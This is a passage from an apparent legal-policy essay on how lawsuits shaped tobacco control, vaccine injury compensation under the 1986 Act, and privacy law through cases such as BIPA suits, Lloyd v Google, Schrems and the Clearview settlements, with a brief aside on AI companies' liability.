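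The effect on teenagers was probably larger. The *US Nicotine Vaping Product SimSmoke Simulation Model* assumes that a 1% rise in price reduces smoking by 0.6% among 14- to 17-year-olds but only 0.1% among people aged 35 to 64. On a $2 packet, an extra 39 cents would mean about 12% fewer teenage smokers and 2% fewer middle-aged ones. The marketing limits may also have helped, but their separate effect is hard to measure because, as *Dramatic Reductions in Cigarette Smoking Prevalence among High School Youth* points out, other anti-smoking policies came in during the same years. Rabin ranks litigation below public information, smoking bans and taxes as a cause of the decline.

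The settlement did not require the states to spend the money on programmes to help people stop smoking, and many spent it on projects unrelated to tobacco or health. By 2025 they had received $201 billion, according to *Up in Smoke* (Wietlispach, 2025).

Critics also say that the agreement gave states a financial interest in smoking. The companies' annual payments fall when they sell fewer cigarettes, so a state that relies on the money for its schools might hesitate to discourage smoking. *Master Settlement Agreement (MSA) Spending and Tobacco Control Efforts* (Jayawardhana, Bradford and colleagues, 2014) tested whether the money was associated with stronger policies, using data on all the states from four years between 1999 and 2006. An extra dollar per resident was instead associated with a lower score on an index of tobacco control. This supports the critics to some extent, although an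 association over four years cannot show that the payments caused the weaker policies.

But states had depended on cigarette taxes long before 1998, and the settlement's incentive to protect cigarette sales is weaker than it looks. The payments depend on national sales, and each state receives a fixed share. If a state with a 2% share persuades its residents to smoke less, it bears only 2% of the resulting cut in payments. The payments also did not stop states from raising cigarette taxes. In Minnesota, which had its own settlement, prices rose by 76 cents a packet in 1999, and *The 20-year impact of tobacco price and tobacco control expenditure increases* reports that later state tax increases added another $3.10.

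The complaint that the agreement protected the established companies is stronger. A manufacturer that had not signed owed the states nothing and could have charged less than those that had. Under the agreement, a state's payments could therefore be reduced if it did not pass a law making non-signers deposit money for each cigarette they sold. Small manufacturers called this a cartel run with the states' help. The states replied that cheap cigarettes from new companies would have undone the price rise, and that someone would have to pay for the illnesses those cigarettes caused. Federal appeals courts rejected the antitrust challenges. Both descriptions seem fair, because the laws kept cigarettes expensive by shielding from competition the companies whose conduct had led to the suits.

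### What the courts decided and what the documents did

All this litigation produced few precedents. *Cipollone* is the most important, and courts still argue about its meaning. In *Altria Group, Inc. v. Good* (2008), a case about the marketing of "light" cigarettes, the trial judge read *Cipollone* as barring the smokers' fraud claims, but the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 that it did not. *Castano* made national class actions over injuries harder to bring, which helped defendants in many other industries. The states obtained $246 billion using Moore's theory, but they settled before the Supreme Court could rule on it. A state that wanted to use the theory against another industry would have had to argue it almost from the beginning.

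In the New Jersey cases, the tobacco companies fought hard against disclosing documents from their joint research body, claiming lawyer-client privilege. Judge Sarokin ruled in *Haines* that the privilege did not apply because it does not cover communications that further a crime or fraud, as PBS explains in its excerpts from his opinion. The Third Circuit set his order aside in 1992 and gave the case to another judge. Minnesota's suit later made millions of pages of internal documents public, according to *Fighting Tobacco Smoking*, and lawyers for individual smokers could use them without paying for the search.

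Willie Evans, the son of one of those smokers, sued Lorillard, the maker of the Newport cigarettes his mother had become addicted to at thirteen. Wietlispach, who compares the tobacco cases with those against social media companies, describes his lawyers' evidence that Lorillard had sought out young smokers as overwhelming. A jury awarded Evans $152 million, and Lorillard later settled for $79 million. Rabin thinks the documents also made it easier for legislators to raise cigarette taxes. He doubts that they directly persuaded many people to stop smoking, since the adult smoking rate stayed fairly flat after the first revelations.

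## Vaccines: lawsuits that led Congress to remove the claims from ordinary courts

Vaccine makers lost an important legal argument in 1974 and faced a rush of lawsuits a few years later. In 1986 Congress moved nearly all injury claims over childhood vaccines out of the ordinary courts and into a federal compensation programme, which left the manufacturers with more legal protection than almost any other American industry. The tobacco companies, by contrast, won most of their legal arguments but still agreed to pay the states $246 billion.

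### *Reyes* and the duty to warn

In May 1970 a nurse at a Texas county clinic gave eight-month-old Anita Reyes a dose of Wyeth Laboratories' oral polio vaccine. About two weeks later Anita had paralytic polio. The vaccine contained live, weakened virus, which very rarely causes the disease. LSU Law's *Court Rejects Nurses as Learned Intermediaries for Mass Immunizations* reports that no doctor was present. The nurse said she had read the package leaflet, but she had not warned anyone of the risk.

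Anita's father sued Wyeth and won before a jury. On appeal, Wyeth relied on the usual rule that a drug maker need only warn doctors, who then weigh the risk for each patient. The Fifth Circuit held in *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974) that this defence fails when the maker has reason to know that no doctor will weigh the risk. The maker must then warn the person vaccinated (or a parent), or make sure that somebody else does. LSU Law's *Mass Immunization Exception to the Learned Intermediary Defense* describes a 1968 case in which the Ninth Circuit had taken the same view. The Fifth Circuit also presumed that a parent who received the warning would have acted on it. Anita's family therefore did not have to prove that her mother would have refused the vaccine, even though polio was spreading in the area and refusing carried its own risk.

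In *Wyeth Laboratories v. Reyes* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court let paediatricians and state epidemiologists file amicus briefs but declined to hear Wyeth's appeal. The appeals court's ruling in *Reyes* soon changed the result of another case, described in the Fifth Circuit's *Givens v. Lederle*. A Florida jury had found for the polio vaccine maker Lederle, but the trial judge ordered a new trial because *Reyes* now bound him, and the second jury found for the plaintiffs.

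A hostile 1985 article on the Cato Institute's website calls *Reyes* the first notably troublesome vaccine decision. It argues that a few federal judges, interpreting state law, were endangering public health to give a windfall to a few badly injured people. When the government planned to vaccinate the whole country against swine flu in 1976, worried insurers refused to cover the manufacturers, so Congress had to make the United States the defendant instead.

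### The whooping cough suits

The next wave of suits concerned DTP, the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough). It contained whole killed pertussis bacteria and often caused fever and occasionally convulsions. In April 1982 a Washington television station broadcast *DPT: Vaccine Roulette*, a documentary that blamed the vaccine for permanent brain damage, and worried parents began to organise.

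Plaintiffs filed nine suits against DTP vaccine manufacturers between 1978 and 1981, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's account in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). By the mid-1980s they were filing more than 200 a year. Plaintiffs demanded more than $3 billion in total between 1980 and 1986, a figure that reflects their claims rather than awards or settlements. Two of the three American manufacturers withdrew from the market. The third, Lederle, estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. When Lederle had production problems in 1984, there were shortages, and federal officials advised doctors to postpone booster doses. The list price of a dose rose from less than a dollar in the early 1980s to $11.40 in 1986, of which about $8 went towards the cost of lawsuits.

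These figures gave the vaccine manufacturers an argument that the cigarette companies never had. The manufacturers earned little from vaccines, so their threat to stop production was credible, and the government badly wanted them to continue. Parents also had reasons to want a change, because lawsuits were slow and most families could not prove that anyone had been careless.

The science behind the suits was weaker than it appeared at the time. In 2006 the neurologist Samuel Berkovic and colleagues tested 14 patients whose severe epilepsy had been blamed on brain damage from the pertussis vaccine. Eleven had mutations in the gene SCN1A that cause such epilepsy. A fever after vaccination may have triggered a first seizure in some of these children, but their genes best explain the lasting illness. Many of the DTP suits therefore probably put pressure on manufacturers to prevent an injury their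 vaccine had not caused.

### How the 1986 programme works

Congress passed the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act in 1986, and its compensation programme opened two years later. Each vaccine dose carries a tax that finances the programme, currently 75 cents per disease the dose protects against. The programme's fund held $4.66 billion in September 2025, according to KFF's *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), and that year it earned more from interest than from the tax.

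An injured person files a petition against the health secretary. A special master, one of eight officials who act much like judges, decides it. The petitioner does not have to show that anyone was at fault. If the injury appears on the Vaccine Injury Table and began within the listed period, the special master normally presumes that the vaccine caused it. For example, the Table lists chronic arthritis for vaccines that contain rubella. For an injury not on the Table, the petitioner has to prove that the vaccine caused it, usually with medical experts.

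The Act limits compensation for pain and suffering to $250,000 and sets the same sum for a death. Congress has never raised either figure, even for inflation. Medical costs and lost earnings have no such limit, so a badly injured child can receive millions.

Petitioners who lose, or who dislike the award, can still sue the manufacturer, but the Act leaves them few claims. It bars claims that rest only on the manufacturer's failure to warn the patient directly, which abolishes the *Reyes* rule for these vaccines. It also generally treats a warning as adequate if it complied with federal requirements. A separate provision requires doctors and nurses to hand out official information sheets, so patients still receive the warning that *Reyes* required.

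### Paying lawyers who lose

The programme also pays the petitioner's lawyer at an hourly rate that the special master considers reasonable. It can pay even if the petition fails, as long as the lawyer brought it in good faith and with a reasonable basis. Lawyers may not take a share of the award.

This fee rule changes which cases a lawyer will accept. Suppose a shoulder injury claim is worth $100,000, has a 60% chance of success and needs $30,000 of legal work. A lawyer on a one-third contingency fee would expect to earn $20,000 and would turn it down. Under the programme, the same lawyer receives about $30,000 whether or not the claim succeeds. For a catastrophic injury worth $6 million, with the same odds, the expected contingency fee would be $1.2 million, but the programme pays only for the hours worked. The rule therefore favours small claims and claims with uncertain but reasonable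 chances. It doesn't let law firms build up large sums to fund lawsuits against another industry, as asbestos firms did before tobacco, and it offers outside investors very little.

The pattern of petitions fits this reasoning. The health department formally added vaccination-related shoulder injuries to the Table in 2017. KFF reports that petitions rose from an average of 466 a year in the decade to 2014 to 1,238 a year from 2015 to 2025, while the average payment fell. The Table's presumption of causation must explain part of the increase, but even with it, many of these petitioners would have struggled to find a lawyer under a contingency fee.

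### Public money and the autism claims

In Britain, legal aid paid for the largest group of vaccine claims, which concerned the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. The solicitor Richard Barr hired Andrew Wakefield, a doctor at London's Royal Free Hospital, as an expert in 1996. The Legal Aid Board agreed to provide £55,000 for research. In February 1998 Wakefield and colleagues published a paper in *The Lancet* about 12 children with bowel disease and developmental disorders. For most of the children, parents or doctors linked the onset to MMR. Some of the children were part of the legal claim. Wakefield did not tell the journal or its readers that he was working for the claimants' lawyers.

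The journalist Brian Deer later used freedom of information law to obtain details of the payments. Wakefield had received £435,643 in fees, plus expenses. Doctors and scientists working for the claimants had received about £3.4 million in total, and the litigation had cost the legal aid budget about £15 million. The Legal Services Commission, which had replaced the Board, stopped funding the claims in 2003 after concluding that they would probably fail. It conceded that it should not have paid for research. Most of the claims then collapsed, and no British court ever ruled on whether MMR causes autism. In 2010 *The Lancet* retracted the paper, and the General Medical Council struck Wakefield off the medical register for serious misconduct.

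American families took the same theory to the compensation programme. More than 5,000 filed petitions, and in 2002 the special masters set up the Omnibus Autism Proceeding to handle them together. A committee of the families' lawyers proposed general theories of causation and chose test cases. Three special masters each heard one case on the theory that MMR and thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative in other vaccines, had together caused autism. Each then heard a second case on the theory that thimerosal alone had caused it. The committee dropped a third theory, about MMR alone, because it had already presented the evidence.

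The families lost the first three cases (*Cedillo*, *Hazlehurst* and *Snyder*) in February 2009 and the other three (*King*, *Mead* and *Dwyer*) in March 2010. None of the decisions was close. In *Cedillo*, the main evidence that measles virus had persisted in the child's gut came from a Dublin laboratory that the British claimants' lawyers had also used. Stephen Bustin, an expert on the laboratory's testing method, had examined the laboratory's work for the manufacturers in Britain. He testified that contamination explained the positive results, and the special master agreed. The Federal Circuit upheld the *Hazlehurst* and *Cedillo* decisions in 2010. The six decisions did not bind the other families, but few had better evidence, and the programme dismissed a large backlog of their petitions in 2011 and 2012.

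In 2007 the government conceded one autism petition, accepting that vaccines had aggravated Hannah Poling's rare metabolic disorder and led to symptoms that included features of autism. Campaigners treated this as an official admission that vaccines cause autism, though the concession covered only her case, which had unusual facts.

In both countries, public money took a weak scientific theory much further than a contingency-fee firm probably would have. In the United States, it at least led to reasoned public decisions after both sides had questioned the experts, while Britain spent £15 million of public money without getting a ruling.

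### *Bruesewitz*: no design-defect claims

Hannah Bruesewitz was six months old when she received Wyeth's DTP vaccine in 1992, and she began having seizures within a day. Her parents filed a petition in 1995, one month after the government had removed her seizure disorder from the Table. They therefore had to prove causation, and they failed. The programme still paid $126,800 towards their lawyers' fees and costs. They then sued Wyeth for design defect, arguing that the company knew of a safer way to make the vaccine but had not used it.

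The case depended on one awkward sentence in the Act, which protects a manufacturer if the side effects were "unavoidable even though the vaccine was properly prepared" and carried proper warnings, as quoted in SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis* (2011). The Supreme Court held, by six votes to two, that this barred all design-defect claims over vaccine side effects. Justice Scalia reasoned that product liability has three traditional grounds, which are bad manufacture, bad warnings and bad design. According to Simpson Thacher's *Report From Washington* (2011), he concluded that Congress had mentioned the first two and deliberately left out the third. He also relied on the bargain behind the Act, arguing that manufacturers would hardly have returned to the market if Congress had taxed their vaccines to pay for compensation and left their liability for design almost untouched.

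Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ginsburg, argued that the majority had made the word "unavoidable" meaningless. She would have required the manufacturer to show in each case that no feasible design could have prevented the injury. A 1986 House committee report supported her reading. She also warned that nobody would now make manufacturers improve old vaccines. The Food and Drug Administration decides whether a vaccine is safe enough to license, not whether a safer one is possible, and manufacturers with few competitors may see no need to change a profitable product.

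Her reading fits the sentence at least as well as Scalia's, but his makes more sense of the Act as a whole. Wyeth pointed out that about 5,000 autism petitions were still pending. If those families could have rejected the programme's decisions and sued over design, manufacturers would have faced much the same threat as in 1985, with even less scientific evidence for the claims.

### Gardasil and the campaign groups

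After *Bruesewitz*, lawyers who wanted to sue over vaccines had to challenge the warnings, the manufacturing or the marketing. The largest recent attempt concerned Gardasil, Merck's vaccine against the virus that causes most cervical cancer. Jennifer Robi, a Californian who blamed the vaccine for a heart condition that had left her in a wheelchair, sued in 2016. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the founder of the anti-vaccine group Children's Health Defense, helped prepare her case and stood to receive 10% referral fees from successful Gardasil suits. His interest in the litigation was therefore financial as well as ideological until he became health secretary in 2025 and gave up the fees.

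In the same year a federal judge in North Carolina dismissed more than 200 Gardasil cases. He held that the FDA's approval of the vaccine's label preempted them, and he found the plaintiffs' scientific evidence far too weak. In June 2026, a month before Robi's trial, Merck agreed to settle all but one of the remaining claims. Claims Journal's *Merck to Settle Bulk of Gardasil Suits for About $50 Million* (2026) reports that Merck will pay more than $50 million for more than 200 cases, or roughly $250,000 each. The total equals about two days of Gardasil sales at their 2023 peak, and Merck said it was considerably less than the cost of defending the cases. The deal let Merck avoid the first jury verdict on the vaccine. It also covers the North Carolina plaintiffs, so an appeals court will probably never review the preemption ruling.

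Campaign groups without a financial stake have had more success when they sued governments. The Informed Consent Action Network, another anti-vaccine group, funded a suit that led a federal judge in 2023 to order Mississippi to allow religious exemptions from school vaccination. In March 2026 the group's lawyer, Aaron Siri, an ally of Kennedy's, petitioned the health department to add more than 300 conditions to the Table and threatened to sue if it refused, according to Axios' *HHS pressed to expand vaccine injury table* (2026).

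### What the government has changed since 2025

Kennedy says the compensation programme is corrupt and removes manufacturers' incentive to make vaccines safe. In January 2026, his department dismissed half the members of the commission that advises on the Table, according to The Regulatory Review's *Stress-Testing Proposals to Add Autism to the VICP* (2026). The same month, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped recommending six vaccines for every child. The American Academy of Pediatrics and others sued, and in March a federal judge in Massachusetts suspended the new schedule. The government appealed in April.

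The schedule matters to injury lawyers because manufacturers have immunity only for vaccines on the Table, and a new vaccine can be added only after the CDC recommends it "for routine administration". Siri argues that the programme does not cover a vaccine that is no longer routine. Other lawyers doubt this, including one quoted in Bloomberg Government's *New US Vaccine Guidance for Kids Raises Risk for Injury Program* who says the protections cannot disappear "by tweet". The Congressional Research Service's *CDC's Updated Childhood Vaccine Schedule* (2026) explains that no court has ever interpreted the phrase and that the Act does not clearly allow the secretary to remove a vaccine from the Table. If he could remove the flu vaccine, for example, people could sue its makers directly, but the makers might still have to pay the tax.

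Adding injuries to the Table would also threaten the programme. If autism were added and 10,000 families each won $500,000, the awards would total $5 billion, more than the whole fund. The CDC estimates that about one in 31 eight-year-olds has autism, and the Act lets people claim for a newly listed injury that occurred up to eight years earlier. Eight years of births would include about 900,000 children with autism. Not all of them would qualify, but a small fraction would be enough to exhaust the fund. A vaccine company's chief executive said in KFF Health News' *Kennedy's Anti-Vaccine Strategy Risks Forcing Shots Off Market, Manufacturers Warn* that losing the fund would affect decisions about whether to go ahead with products.

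In October 2026 the Table still listed 14 kinds of injury for 16 types of vaccine, and the court order against the new schedule was still in force, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*. That month the department opened a clinic for people who report health problems after vaccination and proposed paying doctors to report suspected injuries. It also plans a table of injuries for Covid-19 vaccines, which fall under a separate emergency programme that pays no lawyers' fees and requires stronger proof. By March 2026 that programme had found 95 of 6,827 decided Covid-19 vaccine claims eligible for compensation.

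### Supply, speed and safer design

The strongest argument for the 1986 Act is its effect on vaccine supply. The liability crisis ended as lawsuits stopped driving manufacturers out of the market, and the programme grew from covering six vaccines to covering 16. Other things helped, including higher prices and large government purchases, and the country still had shortages in the early 2000s.

The programme's record on compensation is more mixed. It has paid $4.89 billion, and 48% of decided petitions have succeeded, including many settlements in which the government never accepted that the vaccine caused the injury. Few of the successful petitioners could have proved negligence in an ordinary court. Congress intended petitions to be decided within months, but many take years, partly because the Act allows only eight special masters. The Bruesewitz family's petition was rejected after seven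 years. Ordinary courts can be even slower, as in Robi, which went ten years without a verdict.

American children got safer vaccines after 1986, even if the Act removed a useful pressure for safer design. Regulators and expert committees drove the changes, largely without help from injury suits. By the late 1990s doctors were giving infants a purified pertussis vaccine that caused fewer fevers, and in 2000 the country stopped using the oral polio vaccine that had paralysed Anita Reyes. In 1999 the Act's reporting system helped officials detect a bowel problem linked to a new rotavirus vaccine, and the maker withdrew the vaccine within months.

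Purified pertussis vaccines might have reached the United States sooner if manufacturers had still faced claims over vaccine design. Japan had already adopted one in 1981. But the purified vaccine's protection fades faster, which contributed to later outbreaks of whooping cough, and a jury considering one disabled child cannot easily weigh that drawback against milder side effects. The DTP and autism claims also suggest that vaccine lawsuits tended to penalize manufacturers for the wrong things.

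On balance the Act looks like a good exchange for its time. Congress replaced the threat of lawsuits with a fund and a set of expert bodies, and critics are right that the Act depends on them. In 2025 Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of the committee that recommends vaccines. If the experts lose their independence while the immunity remains, neither regulators nor juries will be well placed to press manufacturers for safer vaccines. Any proposal to limit or preempt AI companies' liability on the same model would also need both a fund and expert bodies.

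## Privacy: class actions, investors, campaigners and a hidden backer

A privacy violation often costs its victim no money, so a lawyer who works for a share of the damages has little reason to take the case. Illinois changed that by setting a fixed amount of damages for each violation. In London, an investor tried to combine the small claims of about four million people. Campaigners in Vienna and Chicago sued to obtain rules rather than damages. In Florida, the billionaire Peter Thiel wanted to ruin a defendant and secretly paid for another man's lawsuit against it.

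### Illinois sets a price

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) in 2008, soon after a company that let shoppers pay by fingerprint went bankrupt and left its customers wondering who would get their data. The Act requires companies to explain what they are doing and obtain written consent before they collect a fingerprint, voiceprint or face scan. Its damages clause, the Illinois General Assembly's *740 ILCS 14/20*, lets a person "aggrieved" by a violation recover $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it was reckless or acted on purpose, or their proven losses if those are larger. The company also pays the legal fees of a person who wins.

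Few people sued under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) at first, partly because it was unclear who counted as "aggrieved". Stacy Rosenbach sued over a Six Flags amusement park taking her 14-year-old son's thumbprint for a season pass without proper consent, but she did not allege that anyone had misused it. In January 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court held unanimously in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* that a person can sue under BIPA without any actual injury, according to JD Supra. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Electronic Frontier Foundation and other campaign groups had filed an amicus brief in the case, according to the consumer group Public Citizen.

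The lawyers who used the ruling most worked on contingency fees. Plaintiffs filed 213 BIPA cases between the start of 2018 and July 2019, according to figures cited by the law firm Holland & Knight (2019). Most were class actions against employers whose workers clocked in by fingerprint. *A Bad Match* (2021), an attack on the Act by the Institute for Legal Reform, a business lobby, puts the total for 2019 at close to 300, almost four times the number for 2018.

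The largest early case concerned Facebook, which had used face recognition to suggest names for people in users' photographs. Facebook argued that this had harmed nobody. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in 2019, and in January 2020 the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the company's appeal. Within days, Facebook agreed to pay $550 million. The trial judge, James Donato of the Northern District of California, found that inadequate, and the company raised its offer to $650 million. He approved the new sum in *In re Facebook Biometric Information Privacy Litigation* (2021) and called it a landmark result.

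More than 1.5 million people claimed at least $345 each, and the lawyers received $97.5 million in fees, according to Courthouse News. Their expenses came to $915,500. Facebook still paid far less than the $6.9 billion it could have owed at $1,000 for each of the roughly 6.9 million class members. It also promised to turn face recognition off by default, and later in 2021 it shut the system down.

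### *Cothron* and a $17 billion fingerprint clock

BIPA sets damages per violation, and in *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023) the Illinois Supreme Court decided what counts as a violation. Latrina Cothron, a manager at the hamburger chain White Castle, had to scan her fingerprint repeatedly at work. White Castle argued that only the first scan could have broken the law. According to the Illinois Legislative Reference Bureau's *2023 Case Report* (2023), the court held that every scan without consent was a separate violation. The three judges who dissented from the 4–3 ruling argued that a person loses control of a fingerprint only once.

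A worker who clocks in and out on 250 days a year for five years, the period for which people can sue, makes 2,500 scans. At the lower rate, those scans would be worth $2.5 million, even if nobody had misused the worker's fingerprint. For 9,500 such workers, the total would be $23.75 billion. White Castle's own estimate for up to 9,500 workers was more than $17 billion, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) Update*. The court pointed out that judges have discretion to award less, but it also suggested that the legislature look at the problem.

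In August 2024 the legislature limited each person to one recovery for repeated collection of the same fingerprint by the same method. This cuts the total in the example from $23.75 billion to $9.5 million. If White Castle had also sent the scans to one outside contractor, that separate violation would bring the total to $19 million. White Castle settled Cothron's case that year for about $9.4 million.

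The 2024 amendment did not make clear whether it applied to cases already in court. In April 2026 the Seventh Circuit held in *Clay v. Union Pacific* that it did. Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) explains that the court ruled this way because the amendment changed only the remedy, not what companies had to do. The Illinois Supreme Court could still disagree, since BIPA is a state law. Lawyers nonetheless expect the ruling to reduce settlements, according to Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026).

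A large class can still expose a company to enormous liability. Apple faces a suit over its Photos app, which groups pictures by the faces in them. Young (2026), in *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans*, reports a potential liability of $5,000 for each of 6.5 million people. In 2022 an Illinois appeals court rejected a similar suit over Apple's face and fingerprint recognition because the data stayed on users' own devices. But in September 2026 the judge in the Photos case held that BIPA can cover encrypted data in Apple's cloud, according to Rijo (2026), in *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos*. The judge also removed one of the three classes from the case.

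### Common cases and grave harms

BIPA's fixed sums depend on how blameworthy the company was, not on how much harm it did. The same sums apply whether a company uses a fingerprint to run a payroll or sells a face scan to a stalker. A contingency-fee firm will therefore look for a defendant with many violations and enough money to pay, and has little financial reason to look for the most harmful violations. Employers with fingerprint clocks were ideal defendants because they had often failed to get written consent, and their own records showed who had scanned a finger and when.

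The comparison with Texas suggests that private lawyers, more than the size of the penalties, made these suits common. Texas had a similar law by 2009, with penalties of up to $25,000 a violation, but only the state attorney general can enforce it. No attorney general did so until 2022, when the state sued Facebook's parent company, Meta. Meta settled in 2024 for $1.4 billion, more than twice what the Illinois class had obtained. Texas has more than twice as many people, so its single suit recovered a comparable sum per resident, but for more than a decade companies there had little reason to fear the law.

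Defenders of fixed damages have good reasons for not requiring these plaintiffs to prove harm. People cannot change their fingerprints after a leak, and a victim of identity theft may never find out which company lost the data. If the law waited for proof of loss, companies could risk leaks at other people's expense. Facebook's retreat from face recognition is some evidence that the threat of damages changed behaviour. Deterrence doesn't justify $2.5 million for a worker who clocked in normally for five years, and the 2024 amendment ruled out such sums while keeping most of the deterrent.

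### *Spokeo* and *TransUnion*

The U.S. Supreme Court was making it harder to sue without an injury while Illinois was making it easier. Thomas Robins found that Spokeo, a website that sells information about people, had wrongly described him as a wealthy married man with a graduate degree. He sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal statute that provides $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation. In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), the Court held that a violation of a statute is not automatically an injury. The plaintiff must also have suffered a "concrete" injury, which can be intangible or a serious risk of harm. The Court sent the case back without deciding whether Robins had met that test, and the Ninth Circuit later found that he had.

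*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) went further. TransUnion, a credit bureau, had compared customers' first and last names with a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers, and put an alert on the file of anyone whose name matched. A car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because of the alert. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people, and a jury awarded them more than $60 million. The Supreme Court held five to four that only 1,853 of them had standing, because TransUnion had sent only their reports to other businesses. The other 6,332 had false alerts in files that no business had seen, which the Court did not consider a concrete injury.

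The two rulings apply only to federal courts. Justice Thomas warned in his dissent that TransUnion's victory might end up hurting the company, because state courts could now hear such class actions instead. In one BIPA suit against the face-search company Clearview AI, the plaintiffs deliberately claimed no concrete harm so that they could stay in state court, while Clearview insisted that its alleged violations had harmed them. The Seventh Circuit sided with the plaintiffs and then refused to reconsider, according to Biometric Update's *Appeals court will not reconsider sending biometric privacy suit against Clearview AI*. A worker with a fingerprint claim can therefore sue in Illinois state court without any injury, even though someone whom a credit bureau wrongly marked as a possible terrorist may have no claim in federal court.

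### *Lloyd v Google*

A funded claim against Google showed how much it matters that British data protection law has no statutory damages. For several months in 2011 and 2012, Google bypassed the privacy settings of the iPhone's Safari browser and tracked users for advertising. American regulators fined it $22.5 million. Richard Lloyd, a former director of the consumer group Which?, sued in 2017 on behalf of about four million iPhone users in England and Wales. He suggested damages of £750 each, or about £3 billion in total. The litigation funder Therium paid for the case, according to UKSC Blog.

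Lloyd used the representative action, an old procedure that lets one person sue on behalf of everyone with the "same interest" without asking them first. This suited an investor, because finding and signing up four million people with claims of £750 each would have been very expensive. But Lloyd could use the procedure to claim damages only if everyone was owed the same amount. He therefore left aside what Google had learned about each person and argued that losing control of their data was in itself damage, which all of them had suffered.

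The UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in November 2021. It held that the Data Protection Act 1998 allowed compensation for financial loss or distress, but not for loss of control alone. *Representation of the people* (2021), on the legal blog Panopticon, gives the court's second reason, which was that damages would still have had to be assessed individually. A user Google had tracked on a single website would probably be owed nothing, and Lloyd had not shown that Google had done more than that to any particular user.

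The judges left open another route, in two stages. A representative could first ask the court to declare that Google had broken the law, and individuals could then claim their own damages. This is little use to a funder. The first stage brings in no money, and a loser in England normally has to pay much of the winner's legal costs. In the second stage, a funder that took 30% of a £750 award would receive £225, which would have to cover the cost of finding the claimant and proving what Google had recorded. Harbord and Owen, in *Lloyd v Google [2021] UKSC 50*, warned that practical difficulties could make the route unviable.

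Lawyers then tried suing for misuse of private information, for which English courts can award damages for loss of control. Andrew Prismall sued Google and its AI company DeepMind on behalf of about 1.6 million patients whose records a London hospital had shared. The Court of Appeal ended the claim in December 2024 because the patients' circumstances differed too much. Funders have had more success with competition law, for which Parliament has created a true opt-out class action that can pay investors. Using it changed the legal question from privacy to monopoly. In 2024 the Competition Appeal Tribunal allowed a funded claim to proceed for about 45 million Facebook users, which argues that Meta abused its market power by demanding too much of their data.

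### Max Schrems and noyb

Max Schrems was an Austrian law student when he began complaining to regulators about Facebook. In 2013, after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance, he asked the Irish data protection regulator to stop Facebook's European subsidiary from sending his data to the United States. The regulator refused because the European Commission had approved such transfers under an arrangement called Safe Harbour. Schrems went to the Irish High Court, which referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice. In October 2015 that court declared Safe Harbour invalid. In July 2020 it also struck down the successor, Privacy Shield, because American surveillance law still gave Europeans too little protection.

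This was a very cheap way to make law. A complaint to a regulator costs nothing to file, and a Court of Justice ruling on an EU measure applies in every member state. Schrems did not have to prove a loss or assemble a class, and he sought no money from Facebook that might have tempted him to settle. In 2017 he founded noyb (short for "none of your business"), a campaign group that is funded by members' fees and donations and files similar complaints across Europe.

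Schrems also tried a funded group claim. In 2014 he sued Facebook in Vienna, seeking €500 for each of 25,000 users who had assigned him their claims. A German funder would have taken a fifth of any winnings. The Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that he could sue in Austria as a consumer over his own claim but not over theirs. The funded claim never reached a decision on damages, although the complaint he brought alone as a student, with no money at stake, changed the rules for thousands of companies.

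His victories were less effective in practice. Companies went on sending data to the United States under standard contracts. The Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for this in 2023, but less than two months later the Commission approved a third arrangement for these transfers. A French politician challenged it, and the EU's General Court upheld it in 2025. Schrems obtained some changes, including new American limits on surveillance and a body to hear Europeans' complaints, but he could not make Congress rewrite its surveillance laws.

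### Two settlements with Clearview

Clearview AI copied photographs from public websites, including social media, and used AI to turn the faces into searchable data. A customer with a picture of a stranger could find other photographs of that person and often their name. This threatened privacy far more than a fingerprint time clock did. After *The New York Times* exposed the company in January 2020, contingency-fee lawyers filed several class actions for damages. The ACLU sued separately under BIPA in an Illinois state court in May, seeking only an injunction.

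Clearview settled with the ACLU in May 2022. It accepted a permanent nationwide ban on giving private companies and individuals access to its database unless it complied with BIPA, an Illinois law. It also agreed to let Illinois residents opt out and not to sell to Illinois police for five years. Since the settlement, its customers have been government agencies and their contractors. Police outside Illinois can still search the faces of people who never agreed to it.

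The class lawyers wanted money, but a retired judge who mediated the talks said Clearview could not pay a judgment even in the tens of millions of dollars. The two sides therefore agreed that the class would receive 23% of the company's value if it was sold or listed on a stock exchange. A court-appointed official could instead demand 17% of its revenue from the date of final approval. The trial judge valued the 23% stake at $51.75 million when she approved the deal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Gets Settlement Approved in Face-Scan Privacy Case* (2025). Clearview did not agree to any further limits on its business.

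All eight of the original class representatives refused to accept these terms, and the lead lawyers replaced them with four others. Public Citizen then represented two class members in an appeal, including its own co-president, Robert Weissman. A campaign group normally has to look for an injured client, but Clearview had collected so many faces that Public Citizen could find one among its own staff. Public Citizen objected that the deal made the victims endorse the activity they had sued over. A bipartisan group of states also objected to the lack of an injunction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025).

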